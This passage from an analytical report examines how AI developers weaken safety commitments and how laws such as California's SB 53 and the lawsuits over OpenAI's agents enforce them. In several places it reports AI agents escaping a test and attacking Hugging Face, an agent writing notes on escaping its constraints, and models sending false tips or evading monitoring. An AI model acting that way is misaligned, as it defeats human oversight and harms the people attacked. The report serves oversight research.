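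Dufresne used the case to ask for the power to fine companies and give them orders, according to a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The day before he reported, the Canadian government had introduced a bill to create a separate digital safety commission with both powers.

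## Does scrutiny lead companies to promise or disclose less?

Monitors began accusing xAI of breaking its safety commitments only after it had published some that they could check, and other developers may have noticed. If only companies that make precise promises can be caught breaking them, a cautious company would make vague promises or none.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when scrutiny would lead a company to promise less. Suppose a precise promise earns the company $2 million more than a vague one, through goodwill and easier recruitment. There is a one-in-five chance that the promise will become too expensive to keep and the company will break it, and a publicised breach would cost $20 million. If monitors catch a quarter of breaches, the expected cost of the promise is 0.2 × 0.25 × $20 million, or $1 million, so the company makes it. If they catch three-quarters, the expected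 cost is $3 million, so the company makes the vague promise instead.

But the company can also make the promise and openly withdraw it if keeping it becomes too expensive. If the bad press over a withdrawal costs $5 million, the expected cost of making the promise is back to $1 million (0.2 × $5 million), even if the monitors catch every breach. The company then makes the precise promise but withdraws it when it is too expensive to keep. So the effect of scrutiny depends on how much it costs a company to withdraw a promise.

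### Rules that Anthropic loosened after missing them

A year after publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy. The web page where it logs policy changes still lists the lapses it reported in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

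Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its rules more flexible. The next version of its policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement.

Anthropic missed precise rules and then made them vaguer, which seems to fit the worry that scrutiny leads companies to promise less. But Anthropic found and published the lapses itself, and it had a practical reason for the longer interval. The three-month deadline had made its teams test often when they could have been improving the tests. Companies may want to avoid precise rules even without outside scrutiny, because such rules are easy to miss for trivial reasons.

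### How the pause pledges changed

Keeping a pledge to pause could burden a developer far more than meeting a testing deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set out what the company would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than it could immediately provide. Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train anything as capable until the company's security was good enough.

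Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced these rules on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | If security is too weak for a model in training, "we will pause training until" it is sufficient | If Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match |
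| If competitors are less careful | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | It "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry on its own |
| Notice of changes to the policy | Before they take effect | Before or on the day they take effect |

Anthropic's old pledge to pause had an exception. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 made the exception the normal case, and Anthropic now promises to pause only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful.

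A breach is also much harder to prove under the new conditions, because they depend partly on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, which outsiders can't check. The conditions apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic must also have "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, or "strong evidence" that its competitors are safe. It concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement.

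The change may already matter. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has passed the "dramatic acceleration" level. If that is right, and if the older definition of that level meant much the same, version 2.2 would have required at least enough security to stop governments from stealing the model. Version 3.0 recommends similar security for the whole industry, but Anthropic has to delay to meet it only if one of the two conditions holds.

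OpenAI had already tied its safeguards to its competitors' conduct in its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, provided that it admitted doing so and remained more careful than that developer. If every developer had such a clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. Several companies now measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry.

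The reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index called the retreat by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from their pause pledges a "moving goalpost". The finding covers both weakened and abandoned pledges, so it doesn't show that the four companies went equally far. The Future of Life Institute advised Google and Anthropic to reverse course. It also found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group. Even a strict pause clause might achieve little if the executives who want to release a model also decide whether the clause applies.

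### Competition, fear, law or a change of mind

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

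In the new policy, Anthropic adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. This is a good defence of revising the policy openly, since a company that quietly redefined its terms would have kept its promise on paper and left monitors with no breach to report. It is a weaker defence of dropping the pledge to pause, because the pledge was meant to bind the company when pausing became difficult, and competitors were always likely to be part of that difficulty.

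Fear of being accused could have produced the same change. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A company that expects trouble keeping a promise has a reason to withdraw it before breaking it. But a company worried about falling behind would have acted at the same time, so the timing doesn't show that scrutiny was the cause.

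The rest of the new policy counts against fear of scrutiny as the main reason. Anthropic took on duties that monitors can easily check, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because competitors' models are just as risky, it must explain this and get explicit approval from its board and from the trust that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic kept publishing the risk reports after METR criticised part of the first one. But it describes the targets in its new safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments", which a company might do to avoid being blamed for missing them.

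There is also little sign that criticism has stopped companies from disclosing awkward facts. The fall in Stanford's transparency scores is weak evidence that it has. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google often reveal things that embarrass the companies. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, is mixed evidence. It requires Anthropic to disclose where it has redacted a public risk report. But Anthropic now has to show the complete text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, as it used to promise. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. With fewer readers, fewer people could tell outsiders if the public version was misleading.

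Anthropic now promises less restraint and more disclosure. Publishing reports sets a company back less than pausing does, which makes competition a more convincing explanation than fear of monitors. Competition would also explain why all four companies retreated, although monitors had accused some of them more often than others. But the four also faced the same political climate and many of the same new laws, which could also explain the retreat.

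It is harder to judge whether legal exposure contributed to the pause pledge's removal. California's SB 53, which makes it risky for a developer to break its published framework, took effect the month before version 3.0. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with that law, so it could have left the pledge in its voluntary policy. Its lawyers may still have disliked the pledge, especially if the company was already planning to go public, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

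Anthropic doesn't claim that the danger has fallen, so a change of mind about the danger doesn't explain much. The company seems to have become more pessimistic about what it could achieve by pausing alone. Part of that argument was already in version 2.2, where Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would add little to the risk if a competitor was reckless.

Internal documents, or interviews with the people who drafted the changes, would be the best evidence of why companies weaken their promises. Without them, researchers could compare which promises companies drop. If companies fear accusations, the dropped promises should be ones that monitors can check, including those that are easy to keep. If they fear competitors, the dropped promises should be the burdensome ones, even where nobody outside could detect a breach. If the law is the reason, the changes should come mainly in documents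 with legal force. If a company has honestly revised its view of the risks, it should tighten some promises as well as loosen others. Four pause pledges are too few to test this, and dropping one fits either of the first two explanations, because a pause pledge is both burdensome to keep and embarrassing to break.

### What the change cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy got much bad press. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in a headline that the company had dialled back its safety commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the headline oversimplified but not wrong. PC Gamer, a computer games magazine, also covered the story, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and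 a lack of effective regulation.

Some people who follow AI safety closely were more upset by the change. Mowshowitz reports that many of them thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety commitments worthless. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, recalled complaining to Anthropic employees that the company had broken an earlier promise not to advance the frontier. He wrote that they told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy was different because it bound the company, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. This is one man's recollection, but others in his position will probably be slower to believe such assurances again.

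Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who graded companies for the AI Safety Index, said the companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description goes further than Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to explain why the benefits justify the risks. But the policy lets Anthropic proceed when it judges the industry's overall risk to be high.

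Anthropic got little credit for announcing the change to its safety protocols and explaining it at length. In July, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) told a general audience that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. If the press treats open and silent revisions alike, a company has less reason to explain its next one.

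Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's policy change. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its valuation reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Other AI shares were also falling at the time, so the drop probably had nothing to do with a policy change made nine months earlier. No resignation or lost customer seems to have been publicly linked to the change, though people who objected may have left without giving a reason.

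Staff could in principle deter such changes. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he says usually then become much more interested in the practice. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should lose recruits when it drops such a practice. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges, so a researcher who wanted to work for a leading developer with a firm pledge had no better option.

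Critics got some of the wording changed. In April, after comments from readers, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, which it said had been true all along. By July the policy said Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Neither sentence obliges it to do anything. In October the company was still planning a policy on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have restored a firm pledge to pause regardless of competitors.

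Anthropic nevertheless slowed down that autumn without having promised to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

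Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would notice this in time. A voluntary delay protects the public as much as a promised one while it lasts, but Anthropic can end it at any time without breaking a commitment.

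### Making it harder to weaken a promise

Rost borrows a definition of accountability that requires that someone can observe what a company does, that a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that the same body can impose consequences. Critics have proposed remedies that would help meet each condition, but all of these remedies have weaknesses.

Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes to a company's safety commitments and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard records such changes independently. Anthropic also keeps its own log and has published marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions, but not for version 3.0, the most important one. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy might have been unreadable.

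Anthropic's archive of roadmap goals is more useful. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and deadline of a goal to match outside testers at getting around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, but that was its own judgment. Tracking also exposes companies that keep good records more than those that keep none.

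Advance notice would let critics demand reasons before a change takes effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force. More than five weeks later, it made clarifications that readers had prompted. A month's notice would have let readers argue over a draft. The company could still have ignored them, and a notice period would delay improvements unless it applied only to changes that weaken promises. A company can also revise a voluntary notice rule. Anthropic did so in version 3.0, which allows it to publish changes the day they take effect, whereas version 2.2 required it to publish them beforehand.

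Grading silence as harshly as a breach would penalize vagueness. In the earlier example, if monitors catch three-quarters of breaches and the company can't withdraw, a $2 million penalty for vagueness would raise the advantage of a precise promise to $4 million, more than its expected cost of $3 million. Some graders already do something similar. Stelling and colleagues give no credit for a practice that a framework doesn't mention. The AI Safety Index gave failing grades to Mistral and DeepSeek, which have published no frameworks, though neither company seems to care much about its grade.

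If making no promise were penalized as heavily as breaking one, a company that had already made a promise would also have less to lose by breaking its word. Companies could avoid the penalty for silence by publishing many precise but undemanding promises. It would be better to penalize silence somewhat less than a breach and to give the most credit for promises that could become burdensome to keep. Graders could also keep judging a company against the strictest pledge it had ever published, so that it gained nothing by withdrawing that pledge, but this would make other companies warier of publishing strict pledges.

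## What changes when a published promise is legally binding?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state's attorney general sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Forlini that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

### What SB 53 requires

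The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". The version signed in September 2025 defines these as companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover certain topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments under the framework. Developers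 generally include this summary in their system cards.

Under SB 53, a company must follow the framework it publishes, but it can change that framework. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law therefore wouldn't have stopped the leading developers from weakening their pause pledges, as long as they did so openly.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly misjudged its compliance may have a defence.

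The fine for each violation is up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The smallest company with these duties earns that much in about 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to make a developer postpone a profitable release. An official finding that it broke the law could do a developer more harm, especially one about to sell shares to the public.

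### A watchdog's report as a lead

Before SB 53, a monitor that found a breach needed journalists to report it and enough readers to care. Now it may need to convince only one official, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bonta can also demand records that a monitor will never see. For example, The Midas Project can establish that an OpenAI system card contains no rating for some danger, but it can't find out whether OpenAI's staff made one and left it out.

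A report for a prosecutor needs the wording of a promise and proof of what the company did, whereas a report for the press needs a story that readers will follow. An omission from a technical document can be a good legal lead even if it is too dull to interest a newspaper.

But monitors can't make Bonta act on a lead, or even find out whether their report has started a confidential inquiry or gone unread. In February, his office said it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

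Under SB 53, officials also get information that monitors don't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the public has no right to see those reports. The law protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they take their concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention journalists or watchdogs, so it doesn't protect an employee who tips off the Midas Project.

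### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

The Midas Project made its first accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

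OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped draft SB 53, read the same documents and wrote that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If a court treated a safety framework the same way, OpenAI couldn't benefit from its own ambiguous wording. But a framework isn't a contract, and judges may be reluctant to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule.

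Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. This makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to believe but doesn't disprove it, because a model can lead those benchmarks and still fall below the threshold.

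OpenAI rated the model High and released it. It argues that it didn't need the safeguards, not that it had them. A breach isn't established, because it depends on a disputed clause and on a capability that nobody can measure well. The Midas Project's complaint about timing is more convincing, because OpenAI could have clarified its framework before the release, when nobody would have suspected it of changing the rule to suit the model.

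### The missing risk tiers

The September allegation depends much less on interpretation. It concerns the risk tiers that OpenAI promised in May in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework attached different safeguards to each tier, so when a tier is missing, outsiders are also unsure which safeguards applied. The disputed releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that their system cards have no section for any of the four risk categories, and the Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

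OpenAI replied that the May document explains how its existing practices fit the rules. This could mean that its ratings under the older Preparedness Framework should count. For cyberattacks they arguably do, since OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level. But if the Midas Project is right that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control, OpenAI had no equivalent rating for that risk.

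OpenAI might also have assigned the tiers privately. That could satisfy a promise to assign them, but SB 53 separately requires a published summary of the assessments, and the system cards would still lack the loss-of-control assessments.

The argument that the May document only explains existing practices is weak, because OpenAI wrote it to meet a legal requirement for a framework and said in it what the company would do with each new model. If a developer could later call such a document a mere description, the duty to follow it would constrain the developer very little.

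The allegation is weaker for harmful manipulation, because that danger doesn't fit easily into SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The same four categories appear in the European Union's code of practice, which suggests that OpenAI wrote one document for both California and the EU. A California court might decide that the manipulation promise is binding only in Europe, if at all.

| How a court might count the violations | Number | Maximum fine |
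|---|---|---|
| One for each category in each of the three releases | 12 | $12 million |
| One for each release | 3 | $3 million |
| One for each model, treating the GPT-5.6 preview and full release as the same model | 2 | $2 million |

If Forlini's account of the documents is accurate, OpenAI promised tiers but didn't publish any. A court would have to decide whether this broke the law, but the case for a violation is strong on loss of control. The public evidence suggests only a paperwork violation and doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any safeguard. Still, the missing rating concerned the danger that had already occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

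### California sues, but not over the tiers

As of December 2026, no official appears to have brought a case under SB 53 over either allegation. But Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

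The California Attorney General sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws much older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice under the first law, but neither claim depends on such a breach.

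SB 53 may have been a poor fit. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the law's reporting rules, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can sometimes also count. SB 53 also punishes developers with fines, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

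Bonta is asking for a small fine of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements or the people they misled.

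Bonta also treats OpenAI's reassurances as part of the offence, alleging that the company told the public its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If he wins on this point, developers could face legal consequences for claims in a blog post, even if those claims never appear in a framework under SB 53. The state would have to show that the claims were misleading, rather than that OpenAI later failed to carry out a plan.

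The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's complaint that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the big developers have found. He has a point, since Anthropic is also based in San Francisco and its models had broken into three organisations. But Bonta says OpenAI's case is unusually serious. The number of agents in the Hugging Face attack, which International Business Times UK puts at about 700, supports his claim.

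The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. Companies can evidently frustrate officials as well as monitors, but an official can take the dispute to a judge.

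In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could order better monitoring of AI agents. He also says the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow, who covers such lawsuits, adds that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

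OpenAI had already made some promises to Bonta that it couldn't withdraw on its own. In October 2025, it needed him and Delaware's attorney general not to object to its restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return. The campaign had opposed the restructuring, but it called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

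Directors of the new for-profit company must put its charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit that controls the company appoints those directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The power to halt a release is similar to a pause pledge, except that a committee decides whether to use it.

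A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* judged how OpenAI had done. On safety, it concluded that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission statement and dismantled safety teams. The site's publisher is probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits by LAist's count, because the site refers to a letter that "we" sent Bonta in May 2026, and the coalition wrote to him that month about the same concerns.

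The critics count four such teams dissolved over about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't establish a breach, because the relevant term, as the site describes it, requires the nonprofit to staff and fund its safety committee properly, not the company to keep any particular team. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much staff a committee needs. Not For Private Gain was less harsh in September 2026, when it found some limited evidence that the nonprofit was trying to carry out its oversight role.

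Some of these critics' best evidence came from disclosures made under other laws and unrelated to any safety commitment. In May, EyesOnOpenAI accused OpenAI of self-dealing over its contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and other OpenAI leaders hold shares. ArcaMax reports that those shareholdings became known because Cerebras had to disclose them to sell its own shares to the public. The report card also uses documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

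The coalition can't enforce the agreement itself. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the coalition's members, asked Bonta to "step in and revisit his agreement". If Bonta thinks OpenAI has done enough, the coalition can publish another report card.

### Other officials and private plaintiffs

The attorneys general of fifteen other states wrote to Altman on 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and not to punish whistleblowers. It also asked the company to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could run such tests safely. The officials relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which do not specifically address AI.

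Much of the officials' evidence came from the press. They cited Reuters on warning signs before the attack, such as notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. They also used a timeline from Hugging Face, a victim of the attack, which recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Unlike journalists, the officials could threaten OpenAI with court sanctions if it destroyed evidence.

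But a letter can't force OpenAI to stop its tests. Alabama's attorney general went further that month and issued a subpoena under the state's law against deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

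The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, is investigating the industry more widely. On 14 October it ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The FTC can act against deceptive claims without an AI law. A broken safety promise could therefore matter in its inquiry if the promise misled customers, although such investigations can take years.

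Private groups can't sue for SB 53's fines, but they can try suing under the Unfair Competition Law. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits drafted a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health database. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they are suing over, which may be difficult for a watchdog even if it has good evidence of that conduct.

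The strongest new powers are in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

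Illinois is due to require audits of developers from 2028. Depending on what they are allowed to see, auditors could check things that outsiders can't, such as whether a company carried out a promised assessment that it didn't publish. OpenAI called for independent audits in California after the Hugging Face attack, when it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53.

However, state laws may not last. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The White House accord he signed with developers in September 2026 also includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. A company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might still break a consumer-protection law.

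### Whom the law reaches

A law can constrain a company that ignores its critics, but how it does so depends on whether the law applies only after the company has made a promise.

| Law or agreement | Does it depend on the company's own promises? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to follow a framework | Yes, but large developers have to publish one | California's attorney general |
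| California's Unfair Competition Law | Partly: misleading promises count, and so do other unfair or unlawful practices | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property |
| California's public nuisance law | No | Mainly public officials |
| EU AI Act | No | The European Commission |
| White House accord | Yes | Nobody |

xAI shows what compulsory rules can add. It had ignored the Future of Life Institute's questions in 2026, yet it rewrote its safety framework and declared that it complied with SB 53. Canada's privacy commissioner could find against it over Grok's sexualised images without any broken safety commitment, and Bonta opened an investigation into the same images in January. Neither official needed xAI to care about its reputation for safety.

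SB 53 does much less about the other companies at the bottom of the AI Safety Index. A developer that can train good models with little computing power can stay below the law's computing threshold, and DeepSeek is known for cheap training. Mistral and Z.ai may be exempt if their revenue is too low. Alibaba's revenue is far above the limit. But if one of its models also passed the computing threshold, California would have to enforce its law against a company in China whose open models anyone can download. The European Commission has a better chance with these companies. Mistral is based in Europe, and the Commission's rules for the riskiest models apply to anyone who supplies them there, whether or not the company signed the code of practice.

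Among the companies it covers, SB 53 puts those that make the most detailed promises at the greatest risk of penalties. Suppose two developers each release three models without assessing loss of control. One had promised a rating for every model, and the other had promised to assess such risks "where appropriate". The first could owe $3 million, while the second could argue that it owed nothing, although the danger to the public is the same. The list of compulsory topics slightly limits the advantage of vague promises, since a developer can't leave out its thresholds altogether, but it can still make them vague or very high.

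OpenAI's promise to assign twelve tiers caused it more trouble than a looser sentence would have, as its lawyers have presumably noticed. Johnston said SB 53 requires little more from companies than a voluntary plan "of your choice" and honesty about it. Stricter minimum requirements would make vague promises less attractive, because a company would have to assess loss of control regardless of its framework. But legislators would have to decide which assessments are worth requiring, and the tests are still poor. In February, even OpenAI could not reliably measure the autonomy on which its own rule depended.
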